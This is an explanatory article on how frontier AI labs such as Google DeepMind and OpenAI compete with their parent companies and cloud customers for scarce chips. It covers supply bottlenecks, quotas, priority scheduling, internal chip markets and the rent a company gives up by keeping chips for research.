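# Competition for compute between frontier AI labs and their parent companies

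## Compute, frontier labs and the companies behind them

Compute is the computing capacity on which artificial intelligence runs. The industry measures it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or the electrical power that the chips draw. Frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the best current level, need enormous quantities of compute, and most of them do not control the supply. Google DeepMind uses chips that its parent company, Google, owns or leases. OpenAI rents nearly all of its capacity from Microsoft and other cloud companies. These larger companies also need chips for the AI in their own products and for renting to outside customers, some of which compete with the lab. When chips are short, the companies have to decide which uses to cut back. They rarely publish how they decide, so much of what outsiders know comes from executives with an interest in the matter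 or from staff who talk to reporters anonymously.

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run a model. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has a series called Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 sold for $34,000 on its release in 2022, and a single chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. Newer chips do far more work than older ones, so analysts measure mixed fleets in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing power.

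Two teams can use the same dataset or finished model at once, but an hour of a chip's time spent on one team's job is unavailable to the other. Software can split a chip between jobs, but each job then gets only part of its capacity. Chip time also can't be saved for later. A team that gives up 1,000 chips for a week loses 168,000 chip-hours, and getting the chips back the following week does not restore them. To catch up, the team needs extra chips, which have to come from someone else if none are spare.

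The usefulness of a chip-hour also depends on when and where it is available. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips at the same time, wired together closely enough to work as one machine. The same number of chip-hours in small lots scattered across the world would be of little use for that run, though they would be fine for many smaller jobs.

### What a lab does with its chips

A lab uses compute for experiments, full training runs and serving. Experiments cover testing ideas in runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the lab never releases. A full training run produces a model that the lab means to release. Experiments and full training runs together make up research and development (R&D). Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer its users. It continues for as long as people use the model and grows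 with the number of users.

The best-documented division of a lab's compute between these uses is OpenAI's from 2024. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute spending that year from financial documents that OpenAI had shown to investors and that journalists had seen. In the documents, training was $3 billion, serving $1.8 billion and research $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, and so doubled the research figure to $2 billion for 2024. That brings R&D to $5 billion, about three quarters of the total. The R&D figure depends on the two-year guess, and because the documents dated from September 2024, the figures for the last quarter were projections.

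Epoch AI's central estimate is that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, only a tenth of the $5 billion spent on R&D. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give about 86 million chip-hours and $130 million. The high ends give 396 million chip-hours and nearly $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of R&D spending.

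Filings from two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in January 2026, made it possible to check whether the pattern held beyond one company in one year. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. As Denain and Wu point out, these are shares of money. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, so their share of the computation performed is probably smaller than their share of spending. Even so, most R&D compute spending seems to go on work that the public never sees, and much of that work comes in pieces small enough for a manager to postpone individually.

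The balance has since moved towards serving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving. By the same estimates, OpenAI's total capacity rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. Applying the spending shares to those totals gives a crude estimate that R&D capacity about tripled, even as its share fell from three quarters to a half. People who complain that a research team has lost compute do not always make clear whether they mean its share or its number of chips, and a team can lose share while gaining chips.

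### Why supply lags demand

Spending more money does not quickly add computing capacity, because capacity grows only as fast as the slowest step in supplying it. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design accelerators, but TSMC fabricates nearly all of the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips need a data centre with cooling and a large enough electricity connection.

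In 2025 the bottlenecks in chip production were memory and packaging. Epoch AI found that the four largest Western chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of each, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor wafers. Manufacturing takes months. TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Building the factories, data centres and power supply takes longer.

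Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its holding company Alphabet, has described the delay from the buyer's side. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) summarises an October 2026 podcast interview in which he said that today's supply reflects choices he made in 2024 and that Google plans two to three years ahead. He added that companies across the industry would have preferred to plan for twice the supply. In an interview that April, he named memory as a critical near-term limit. The marketing news site PPC Land reports him saying that the leading memory makers could not dramatically raise their capacity soon, and that permits slowed construction even in states that welcome it, such as Texas. Pichai has an interest in blaming physical limits and planning for his cloud division's unfilled orders, but his account fits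 what Epoch AI found in the supply chain. It implies that within any given year a company is mostly dividing a stock of chips that it fixed some time ago.

For most of 2026, compute was in short supply. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and described even this as too little to meet demand. Labs that needed compute quickly paid heavily for it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, equal to 58 per cent of its revenue. This included $5 billion of short-term commitments, priced much higher than multi-year contracts, according to a company filing reported by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost) in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

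Then, in late November, supply suddenly exceeded demand in part of the market, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to the outlet's figures, which the Chinese news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press) relayed in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). One cause was a new American export-control order that left chips stranded on the domestic market. Another was weaker demand, caused by more expensive financing and delays in building data centres. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* added that people who trade in GPUs had the impression that some developers had committed to more servers than they could use.

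It is too early to call the shortage over. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, confirmed that it had cut its price for small clusters but said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive. Musk has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because small clusters cannot do the work of one large cluster, and frontier labs compete for the large ones.

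### Owners, partners and customers

A lab can be owned by the company whose chips it uses, be its partner, or simply be its customer. An owned lab, such as Google's DeepMind, is a unit or subsidiary of the larger company. Management decides how much compute it gets, and it has no supply contract to enforce against its parent. A partner lab is a separate company tied to a larger one by investment and a compute contract. OpenAI is the standard example, with Microsoft as its main investor and long its main cloud supplier. What OpenAI can demand depends on terms that the two have renegotiated more than once. A plain customer has only a rental agreement and no special priority in its supplier's plans. Anthropic is a customer of SpaceX, which rents it capacity in data centres that SpaceX also uses for its own AI unit, SpaceXAI.

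These terms describe relationships, and one company can have several. Google owns a lab, rents chips to outsiders and, according to Epoch AI, is a customer of SpaceX. OpenAI has suppliers besides Microsoft.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give a sense of the scale, and of how much outsiders do not know.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Where the chips come from |
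|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies, by contract |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies, by contract |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

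The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are proportionally the widest because Epoch AI is unsure how Google and Meta divide their chips between the frontier lab, cloud customers and other AI work. For DeepMind, the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. Without figures from inside Google, any claim that DeepMind's allotment rose or fell last year is subject to that uncertainty.

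Epoch AI has concluded that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the five labs, but the labs' share has been growing. The capacity that chip designers add each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2025. A lab can grow faster than the total supply only by taking a larger share of it, and inside a company like Google, the extra compute comes from other teams or from customers.

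### Three levels of contest

"Competition for compute" covers at least three different contests, and they have different winners and losers.

At the first level, outside customers compete with the company's own uses for computing. Microsoft rents computing to other firms through its cloud service, Azure, and sells an AI assistant, Copilot. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Copilot was getting chips ahead of Azure customers, but it did not establish how a lab fared.

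The second level of competition is inside the company, between its products and its lab. Google needs accelerators to put AI answers into its search engine, and DeepMind needs them to develop the next model. Pichai says that DeepMind's frontier research gets compute ahead of the company's other businesses. When the lab is a partner, the competition is between two separate companies. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models inside Copilot on chips that OpenAI might have used for research, and the two companies have to settle by contract what an owner could decide alone.

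At the third level, projects inside the lab compete with each other. A team studying a new training method needs chips for its experiments, but so does the team preparing the flagship model, the main general-purpose model that the company's AI products are built on. The lab's total compute can stay the same, or even grow, while some researchers have none for their work.

OpenAI fits this scheme a little awkwardly because it is a lab that sells its own products. It divides compute between serving ChatGPT and running experiments within one organisation, which is a third-level choice. Google's equivalent choice, between search and DeepMind, is at the second level, so comparisons between the two companies need to allow for this difference.

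It is harder to tell whether a parent has taken compute from its lab when the lab moves its own chips to a model the parent needs. Suppose an owned lab has 100,000 chips, 60,000 training the flagship model and 40,000 running small projects. The flagship falls behind schedule, and the parent's products need it, so the lab pauses half of the small projects and moves their 20,000 chips to the flagship.

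The lab had 100,000 chips before the pause and still has 100,000 after it. The 20,000 chips moved from one kind of lab work to another, so this is a contest at the third level, although the flagship got them because of the parent's commercial needs. If the parent had instead taken those chips to serve the current model to its users, the lab would have been left with 80,000, and the contest would have been at the second level. The level depends on what the chips were used for before and after the change.

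Who ordered the pause and where the chips went are separate facts. Pichai told his April interviewers that he spends an hour a week reviewing compute by project and by team, so a parent's chief executive can intervene at the third level. If headquarters ordered the pause, the people who worked on the small projects could reasonably say their work lost out to the products. But the lab still has its full capacity after the pause and can restart those projects once the flagship is done, whereas a lab that has lost 20,000 chips to serving has to win them back from a product with users.

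The two can also happen in sequence. A parent might cut the lab's share of compute in spring, and the lab could then protect the flagship by cutting small projects in summer. The parent's cut is a loss at the second level, and the lab's cuts are a loss at the third. Only the lab's total compute over the whole period would show the parent's cut.

Such a pause is easy to misreport. The people most likely to describe it are the researchers whose work stopped. They know that their chips went to a model needed for the company's products, and "the products took our compute" is a fair account of how that felt. But they may well not know the lab's total compute, and a reporter usually cannot look it up. The name "Gemini" adds to the confusion because Google uses it for both a family of models and the app that runs on them. A report that chips "went to Gemini" could mean that DeepMind was training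 a model or that Google was running a consumer product.

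## Ways to divide a fixed stock of chips

A company that is short of chips can ration them in five main ways: planning ahead, giving teams quotas, ranking jobs by priority, charging internal prices, and leaving the decision to executives. Most large companies combine several, and Google has used all five.

An invented company with 1,000 chips makes these methods easier to compare. The team training its flagship model wants 700 chips, the team serving the current model to users wants 400, and a group doing exploratory research wants 200. The requests total 1,300 chips, so the company has to refuse requests for 300.

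### Forward planning

Meta plans how to divide its accelerators long before they arrive, as its engineers describe in *Meta Capacity Planning for AI Training Hardware*. Product groups such as Instagram and Threads forecast how many they will need each quarter for five years. A central infrastructure team turns the forecasts into a plan that fits the budget and the available power and floor space. Meta orders the servers only after senior managers have weighed the expected returns of the competing requests and approved a final version. Each product group receives a "capacity contract" that fixes how much it will get, which may be less than it asked for, and for how long.

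Meta's infrastructure team used to make the forecasts itself. It knew what its computing platforms cost to run but not how much of that cost each product caused. The product groups know their own plans better, though they also have more reason to ask for too much.

In April 2026 Pichai told Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by the Stripe co-founder John Collison, that Google's cloud division draws up its own plan, which the company funds alongside its internal needs. As part of that planning, Google signs long-term contracts with customers, and Pichai called its commitments to them "sacrosanct". Suppose 300 of the invented company's 400 serving chips run the model for business customers with contracts like these. That leaves only 700 chips to ration among teams that still want 1,000.

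Planning favors teams that can predict well in advance what they will need and what the company will get in return. Exploratory researchers struggle to predict either, because they don't yet know whether an idea works, let alone how many chips it would need in two years if it does.

The forecasts are also often wrong, and not only for research. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's current system for dividing training chips, calls it "highly questionable" that anyone can predict a team's needs for a whole quarter. Some demand comes from scheduled training runs, but some comes in short bursts before a demonstration or a conference deadline. Supply changes too, because new chips arrive daily, often off schedule, and managers take chips back at short notice when user traffic surges. To cope, Google kept large reserves of chips that did little useful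 work until they were needed.

### Quotas

A quota caps what a team may use in a given period. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the quotas in Borg, the system that ran most kinds of computing job at Google. A quota set the most processor capacity, memory and disk space that a team's jobs could request at one time, usually for months. When a user submitted a job, Borg rejected it immediately if the team's quota was too small. Quota for high-priority work cost more. Google limited this quota to what the machines at a site could supply, so a team that held some could expect its jobs to run.

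Google urged teams to buy no more quota than they needed, but many overbought as insurance against a future shortage. Google responded by overselling quota at low priorities and gave every user unlimited quota at the lowest priority. However, Borg could accept a low-priority job and then leave it waiting for a free machine.

The simplest way to set quotas in a shortage is to cut every request by the same proportion. The invented company can meet 77 per cent of what its teams want, so the flagship run gets 538 chips, serving gets 308 and exploratory research gets 154. Nobody has to judge whose work matters most, and the researchers keep most of what they asked for. But the same proportional cut harms some work more than others. Serving is 92 chips short, so at busy times users get slow answers or none. The flagship run takes at least 30 per cent longer than it would on 700 chips.

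Proportional quotas also reward exaggeration. If the flagship team asks for 1,400 chips, the requests add up to 2,000 and the team gets the 700 it wanted. Serving falls to 200 and exploratory research to 100. If the other two teams then double their requests too, the allocations return to what they were, but managers can no longer tell from the requests what each team needs.

Another problem is that a team may not use its quota all the time. *Kant* (2025) describes a scheduler for large AI clusters with two modes for handling this. In isolated mode, each team can use only its own quota, which protects its share but can leave chips idle while other teams wait. In shared mode, teams can borrow unused quota. This keeps more chips in use, but the owner may have to wait to get them back unless the scheduler can interrupt the borrower. *DeepShare* (2026), another scheduling paper, cites large-scale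 records of shared GPU clusters that show persistent underuse.

A company can make quotas more flexible by counting chip-hours over time, so that a team that uses little this week has a stronger claim next week. Sivan and colleagues object that such schemes still treat every request as equally valuable. Their proof uses an example with two teams, two chips and two rounds, say weeks. The first team badly needs both chips in the first week and has little use for them in the second, and the other team is in the opposite position. Both ask for two chips each week, so the scheme gives them one each. Each team would be almost twice as well off if it had both chips in the week it needed them.

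### Priority and pre-emption

One way to divide chips is to rank jobs by importance. Borg gave every job a priority, in bands from monitoring and production at the top, through batch work, to "best effort" at the bottom. If an important job needed room on a machine, Borg killed less important jobs there, starting with the lowest priority, and put them back in the queue. Google barred production jobs from pre-empting one another so that each displaced job wouldn't displace another in turn.

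Killing a job destroys any work that it has not saved. This matters especially in AI, where a training run can last for weeks. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Microsoft dealt with this. Its Singularity scheduler pauses all parts of a job at a consistent point and saves their full state, including the contents of the chips' memory. It later resumes the job from the same point, if necessary in another part of the world. It can also move a running job onto fewer chips. Researchers don't have to change their code. In Microsoft's tests, supporting these features slowed normal running by no more than about 3 per cent, and moving or resizing a job took tens of seconds.

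Because pre-emption no longer destroyed work, Microsoft could offer different degrees of protection from it. Shukla and colleagues measure protection by dividing the time a job would take on dedicated chips by the time it actually takes. They give illustrative guarantees of 95 per cent for the top tier and 70 per cent for the middle tier, with no guarantee for the bottom tier. A job that needs 100 hours on dedicated chips would finish within about 105 hours in the top tier and 143 in the middle. Singularity handles serving as well as training, and when users' demand rises, it shrinks or pre-empts training jobs to make room.

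Meta combines priorities with quotas in a scheduler for AI training. According to *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each team has a quota and one of seven priority levels, which Meta assigns by hand based on business priorities. A team's jobs run at its own level until they have used up the quota. Any further jobs run at the lowest level, on chips that higher-priority jobs aren't using. Low-priority experiments therefore keep Meta's training clusters full.

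Among jobs with the same priority, the scheduler favours those that have waited longer and those from teams that have used less than others. At the time of the paper, 54 per cent of workloads were at a single priority level, so these tie-breaks must have mattered a good deal. Waiting never raises a job's priority level, so in a long shortage a low-priority job can wait for as long as more important work keeps arriving.

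Some of Meta's shortage came from a mismatch between where its chips were and where users chose to run their jobs. In the most overloaded region, GPU demand from high-priority jobs was 2.63 times the supply. That ratio fell to 0.98 once the scheduler chose regions for users and copied the training data to match.

Suppose the invented company ranks serving first, the flagship second and exploratory research last. Serving gets its full 400 chips, so users notice no shortage. The flagship gets the remaining 600, and its run takes about 17 per cent longer than planned instead of 30. Exploratory research gets none, so the researchers can work only when the others need less. If serving needs just 250 chips at night, the flagship goes up to 700 and the researchers get 50 until morning. Pre-emption like Microsoft's would let them resume the same experiment each night, but they could not run anything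 that needs 200 chips at once or promise a result by a certain date.

Strict priority ranks whole kinds of work, even though the company has to decide where the next few chips should go. The flagship gets its last 50 chips, which shorten a long training run slightly, before exploratory researchers get their first 50, which may determine whether anyone tests an idea at all. Teams also have a strong reason to get their work into a higher class, because a researcher may gain far more chips by having a project count as flagship work than by finding a way to do the same experiment with half as many.

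### Internal prices

Prices let a team show how much it wants its first chips and how much less it wants the rest. Google tried this with ordinary processors, memory and disk space well before the present shortage. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget et al., 2009) describes the experiment, in which Google gave engineering teams budgets of internal money. Each team entered the bundle of resources it wanted, any alternatives it would accept, and the most it would pay. Teams could also offer resources for sale.

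Google set a starting price for each resource, which was higher where the machines were busier. Software then ran what economists call a clock auction:

1. It added up what all the teams wanted at the current prices.
2. Wherever demand exceeded supply, it raised the price.
3. It repeated the first two steps until no resource was oversubscribed, and then charged every winner the same price per unit.

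With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes. Google ran six trial auctions over several months. Most successful bids were for space in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from crowded ones, as Google wanted. Some teams paid a large premium to stay in a crowded cluster because moving their software would have cost them even more, which central planners would have found hard to know. Teams also learned to profit from price differences between auctions, so Google designed a sturdier budgeting process that discouraged hoarding and inflated estimates.

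Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, let its researchers buy chips in an internal market. In Bloomberg's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, two former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, recall that each researcher received credits to spend on chips, whose prices moved with demand. Goldie said that some pooled their credits, or used those of teammates who were on holiday or asleep. Pooling helped because many experiments are useless below a certain size. Ten researchers with enough credits for five chips each can take turns running an experiment that needs 50. They have to convince one another, rather than a manager, that the experiments are worth running. Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, Dai told Bloomberg, but supply is tight whenever the company trains a large model, and in 2024 one such run halted some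 projects for about a quarter.

Sivan and colleagues describe a much larger market, which divides several hundred thousand training chips among all of Google's business units. Those chips make up a double-digit percentage of the company's AI fleet. Company-wide administrators set each unit's purchasing power, and the unit's administrators give its teams a regular income in credits. Researchers submit jobs in the usual way and can set a maximum price, and software bids for them. About once a minute, the system sets a price for each type of chip at which demand matches supply.

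If a team wants *d* chips and bids *b* credits when the price per chip is *p*, it gets *d* or *b*/*p* chips, whichever is smaller. A team that wants 100 chips and bids 120 credits gets all 100 at a price of 1 credit per chip, but only 60 at a price of 2. Business units can't increase their purchasing power by issuing more credits. If a unit has purchasing power *W* and issues *C* credits an hour, each credit is worth *W*/*C*, so issuing twice as many halves the value of each.

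Sivan and colleagues compared chips of the same type in the market and in a conventional pool of similar size. Jobs occupied 93 per cent of the chips in the market and 75 per cent in the conventional pool. Jobs that were only filling gaps, with no allocated claim on their chips, occupied under 6 per cent of the market and 33.5 per cent of the conventional pool. Jobs with an allocated claim therefore occupied about 87 per cent of the market and 42 per cent of the conventional pool. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and Sivan and colleagues had built the market themselves. Some occupied chips may also have been doing work of little value. Still, the difference is large, and it is what one would expect if teams can release chips they don't need and spend the credits later.

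The market also used the reserves that planners had kept idle. Managers could now get chips back within minutes, so they could safely lend out those held for traffic surges or for their eventual owners. Over ten weeks, these loans added roughly 25 per cent or more to the market's capacity.

In return, teams lost certainty, because a rise in price can interrupt a running job. Pre-emption was somewhat more common than under fixed quotas. To limit interruptions, the system accepts a bid only if the team has enough credits to sustain it for two hours. In about 10 per cent of cases, teams had enough quota but still had to compete for chips in the location where they needed them.

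Participants could also cheat. A business unit could issue many credits, let its teams save them, and then cut the supply so that the savings rose in value. A team could also submit a huge job that had little chance of starting. This would raise prices for everyone else at no cost to the team, since teams pay only for jobs that run. Sivan and colleagues present these as risks in a hostile setting and note that Google's rules forbid deliberately disrupting others.

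Google's market allocates chips for training but not for serving. When a product needs more chips to serve its users, managers can take them out of the market, which raises prices for the remaining training teams. The market spreads the loss among those teams, but product teams never have to bid for the chips they use for serving.

In the invented company, serving does have to bid. It offers 3 credits a chip, and the flagship team offers 2. The exploratory group offers 5 credits each for its first 50 chips, enough to run one important experiment, and 1 credit each for the other 150. The auction fills the highest bids first, so exploratory research gets 50 chips and serving gets 400. The flagship team gets the remaining 550, and its bid sets the price at 2 credits a chip. The last column of the table values each chip at what the team that received it bid.

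| Method | Flagship (wants 700) | Serving (wants 400) | Exploratory research (wants 200) | Value in credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional quotas | 538 | 308 | 154 | 2,354 |
| Strict priority | 600 | 400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Auction | 550 | 400 | 50 | 2,550 |

The auction differs from strict priority only in moving 50 chips from the flagship to the researchers. The flagship values those chips at 100 credits, and the researchers value them at 250. Proportional quotas do worst because they give the researchers 104 chips that they value at only 1 credit each, while serving gets fewer than it needs.

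The auction was bound to score best on this measure because it fills the highest bids first. But the measure is only as good as the company's allocation of credits. The researchers paid 100 credits for their 50 chips. If managers had given them only 60, they would have got 30 chips, however good their idea was, and the other 20 would have gone to the flagship. The result also depends on the bidding rules, which in the 2009 auction gave a team a whole bundle or nothing. Under that rule, if the flagship team had bid only for a bundle of 700, it would have dropped out once the price passed 2 credits, and 550 chips would have gone unsold.

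Deng, Fikioris and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on Google's market, acknowledge in *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* that much depends on the credits. They say that budgets in such a company are set outside the market and reflect strategic priorities and profit potential. Their narrower defense of the market is that it works better than giving each team a share of every resource according to its priority. Under that system, teams would waste whatever they could not use, and someone would have to recalculate the shares whenever supply or demand changed. Prices solve both problems, but the company must still decide how much exploratory research it should want.

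### Decision by executives

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, spends an hour a week on compute to try to make sure that chips go to the most worthwhile projects. Asked on the podcast Cheeky Pint how Google compares projects as different as YouTube's recommendations and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, he said that dividing up TPUs, Google's AI chips, had made the question more pressing than ever, since even Waymo needs them. He judges long-term projects by their technical progress and by a partly intuitive sense of what they could be worth in five or ten years. He also looks forward to having AI help with these decisions once it can draw on all the company's data.

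An executive can consider things that the bids leave out. Suppose the invented company's chief executive learns that a rival will release a strong model next month. On 550 chips the flagship run will take 27 per cent longer than planned, so she may take the researchers' 50 chips to speed it up. Or she may protect those chips because their idea could matter in five years, even if the researchers have no credits left to bid with. If she already knows how much the first 50 chips matter, she can order the same allocation that the auction would produce.

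Sivan and colleagues point out that the people who allocate chips across a company understand its goals but often can't tell how urgent a particular job is or whether it could run elsewhere. Engineers know those details but can't see how their work compares with everyone else's. Pichai's review, at an hour a week, is too short to combine what both groups know for every team at Google, so it probably has most effect on the largest blocks of chips and the hardest disputes.

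Executive discretion also rewards people who can get a senior manager's attention. Bloomberg reported that access to compute affects which leaders DeepMind's researchers align themselves with. Goldie, who left to found a start-up, said she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". She also said Google had offered her more compute to stay. If so, her allotment would have depended partly on her readiness to leave, which is a poor guide to where chips are most useful. Goldie and the other founders in the article have an interest in making life outside Google sound attractive. Google told Bloomberg it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute that balances the needs of today's customers and users against long-term research.

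Managers also influence who gets chips when a scheduler or a market allocates them, because they set the priority levels at Meta and each business unit's purchasing power at Google. A researcher who loses chips to a higher-ranked job or a higher price may have lost them because of a decision a manager made before the job was in the queue.

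## Opportunity cost: what a chip earns in research and on the rental market

The opportunity cost of a chip is what it would have yielded in the best use its owner gave up. If a company could rent its chips to outsiders, every chip in its own lab costs it at least the rent it gives up. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that in November 2026 Elon Musk warned SpaceX's engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence, because Anthropic and Google were paying billions to rent the same capacity.

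### The allocation rule

A company gets the most value from its chips by moving them into research until the expected value of one more there equals the rent it would fetch. Expected value is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose a company has *N* chips and uses *r* of them for research, with expected value *V*(*r*). It rents out the rest at a price *P* each, so its total is *V*(*r*) + *P*(*N* − *r*). Moving one more chip into research adds its marginal value there, *V*′(*r*), but loses *P* in rent. As long as each extra research chip adds less than the one before, the total peaks where *V*′(*r*) = *P*.

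In practice the company has to compare blocks of chips, because an experiment that needs 5,000 may be worth nothing on 4,000. Suppose it has four blocks of 5,000 and can rent out each for $125 million a quarter. In research, the first block would be worth $400 million, the second $280 million, the third $160 million and the fourth $90 million. The company should keep three blocks and rent out the fourth, which would earn $35 million more from a tenant. It should compare the rent with the value each block adds, rather than with the average across all four, which the lab could truthfully say is $233 million, far more than the rent.

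If the tenant is a competitor, the company should subtract from the rent any harm that renting does to its own business. Suppose that a rival using the fourth block would take $50 million of sales from the company's own model. The block then earns a net $75 million, and the lab should have it. The deduction makes sense only if refusing to rent would prevent the lost sales. If the rival can rent equally good chips elsewhere, the company loses both the sales and the rent by refusing.

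The company can look up the rent in its own contracts, but nobody quotes a price for the research. Suppose an experiment on one of the 5,000-chip blocks would be worth $2.5 billion if it worked. It would need at least a 5 per cent chance of working to justify giving up $125 million in rent. Its expected value is $75 million at 3 per cent and $200 million at 8 per cent, but few people could tell those chances apart in advance. If the payoff took three years to arrive and the company discounted it at 10 per cent a year, the break-even chance would rise to 6.7 per cent. The $2.5 billion is also a guess, because it depends on what rival labs discover in the meantime.

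### What 5,000 GPUs cost for a quarter

In June 2026, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to rent about 110,000 recent Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029. That is about $8,400 per GPU a month, or $11.50 an hour. If SpaceX kept 5,000 such GPUs for one quarter of research, it would forgo about $125 million in rent.

The fee covers CPUs, memory and associated components as well as GPUs, according to Verdict, so dividing it by the number of GPUs overstates what a bare chip is worth. The fee per GPU is still the right figure for this comparison, because SpaceX's researchers would need the same supporting equipment and the chips would draw power either way. SpaceX should subtract only the costs it would avoid without a tenant, such as customer support.

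In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found much less committed revenue in SpaceX's filings than the headline suggests. Google paid a reduced fee until October. If SpaceX missed a delivery deadline of 30 September, Google could, after a month's grace, end the lease or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. From the end of 2026, either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. The full 33 months would bring in about $30 billion, but if either side gave notice at the first opportunity, Google would pay for only about six months, or $5.5 billion.

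SpaceX's other large lease, to Anthropic, covers roughly 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $3,850 per GPU, less than half of what Google pays. Anthropic's chips include older ones, such as Nvidia's H200, which probably explains much of the gap. Some of the chips were also hard for SpaceX to use itself. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its first large data centre to the others. Even a modest rent for such chips may exceed the value SpaceX's own lab could get from using them.

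Rents also change quickly. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, roughly what its large customers pay. SemiAnalysis also said that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the going rate. 钛媒体 summarised the report in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

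| Price used | Dollars per GPU-hour | Rent forgone on 5,000 GPUs for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Lease to Google | 11.50 | $125 million |
| Original lease to Anthropic | 5.30 | $58 million |
| Small Blackwell cluster before the cut | 15–15.50 | $164–170 million |
| Small Blackwell cluster after the cut | 10–12 | $110–131 million |
| H200s offered for early 2027 | 5 | $55 million |

The small-cluster rows are probably the best guide for a research team that wants 5,000 Blackwell chips. The falling rents that Musk described apply to deployments of roughly that size or smaller, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). So the same three months of research became about $35–60 million cheaper within weeks.

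A company can have a market price for its chips without renting any out. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* reported that Google described the SpaceX lease as bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses. If Google is willing to pay $11.50 an hour for another GPU to serve customers, then keeping a comparable chip at DeepMind costs Google about that much too, because moving it to serving would save the rent on one of SpaceX's.

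### What a company gives up in a long lease

A company that rents out a chip by the month can soon take it back if its lab finds something promising. If it signs a three-year lease, it gives up that option, which has value even if the company never uses it.

Suppose a block of 5,000 chips would earn $125 million a quarter in rent but be worth only $100 million in research, so renting it out is right for now. There is also a 30 per cent chance that, by next quarter, the lab will have a result that makes the block worth $300 million in research. A fixed lease for both quarters brings in $250 million. If the company rents the block for one quarter and then decides again, it can expect $125 million for the first quarter and $177.5 million for the second (30 per cent of $300 million plus 70 per cent of $125 million), or $302.5 million in total. It should sign the longer lease only if the tenant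 pays at least $52.5 million extra.

A long lease protects the company if rents fall. In the same example, suppose rents are certain to drop to $95 million in the second quarter. The company would then use the block for research even without a breakthrough, and its expected total would be $285 million, still more than it would get from the fixed lease. Flexibility is worth less if breakthroughs are rarer, if rents could fall much further, or if lenders will finance a new data centre only against long contracts.

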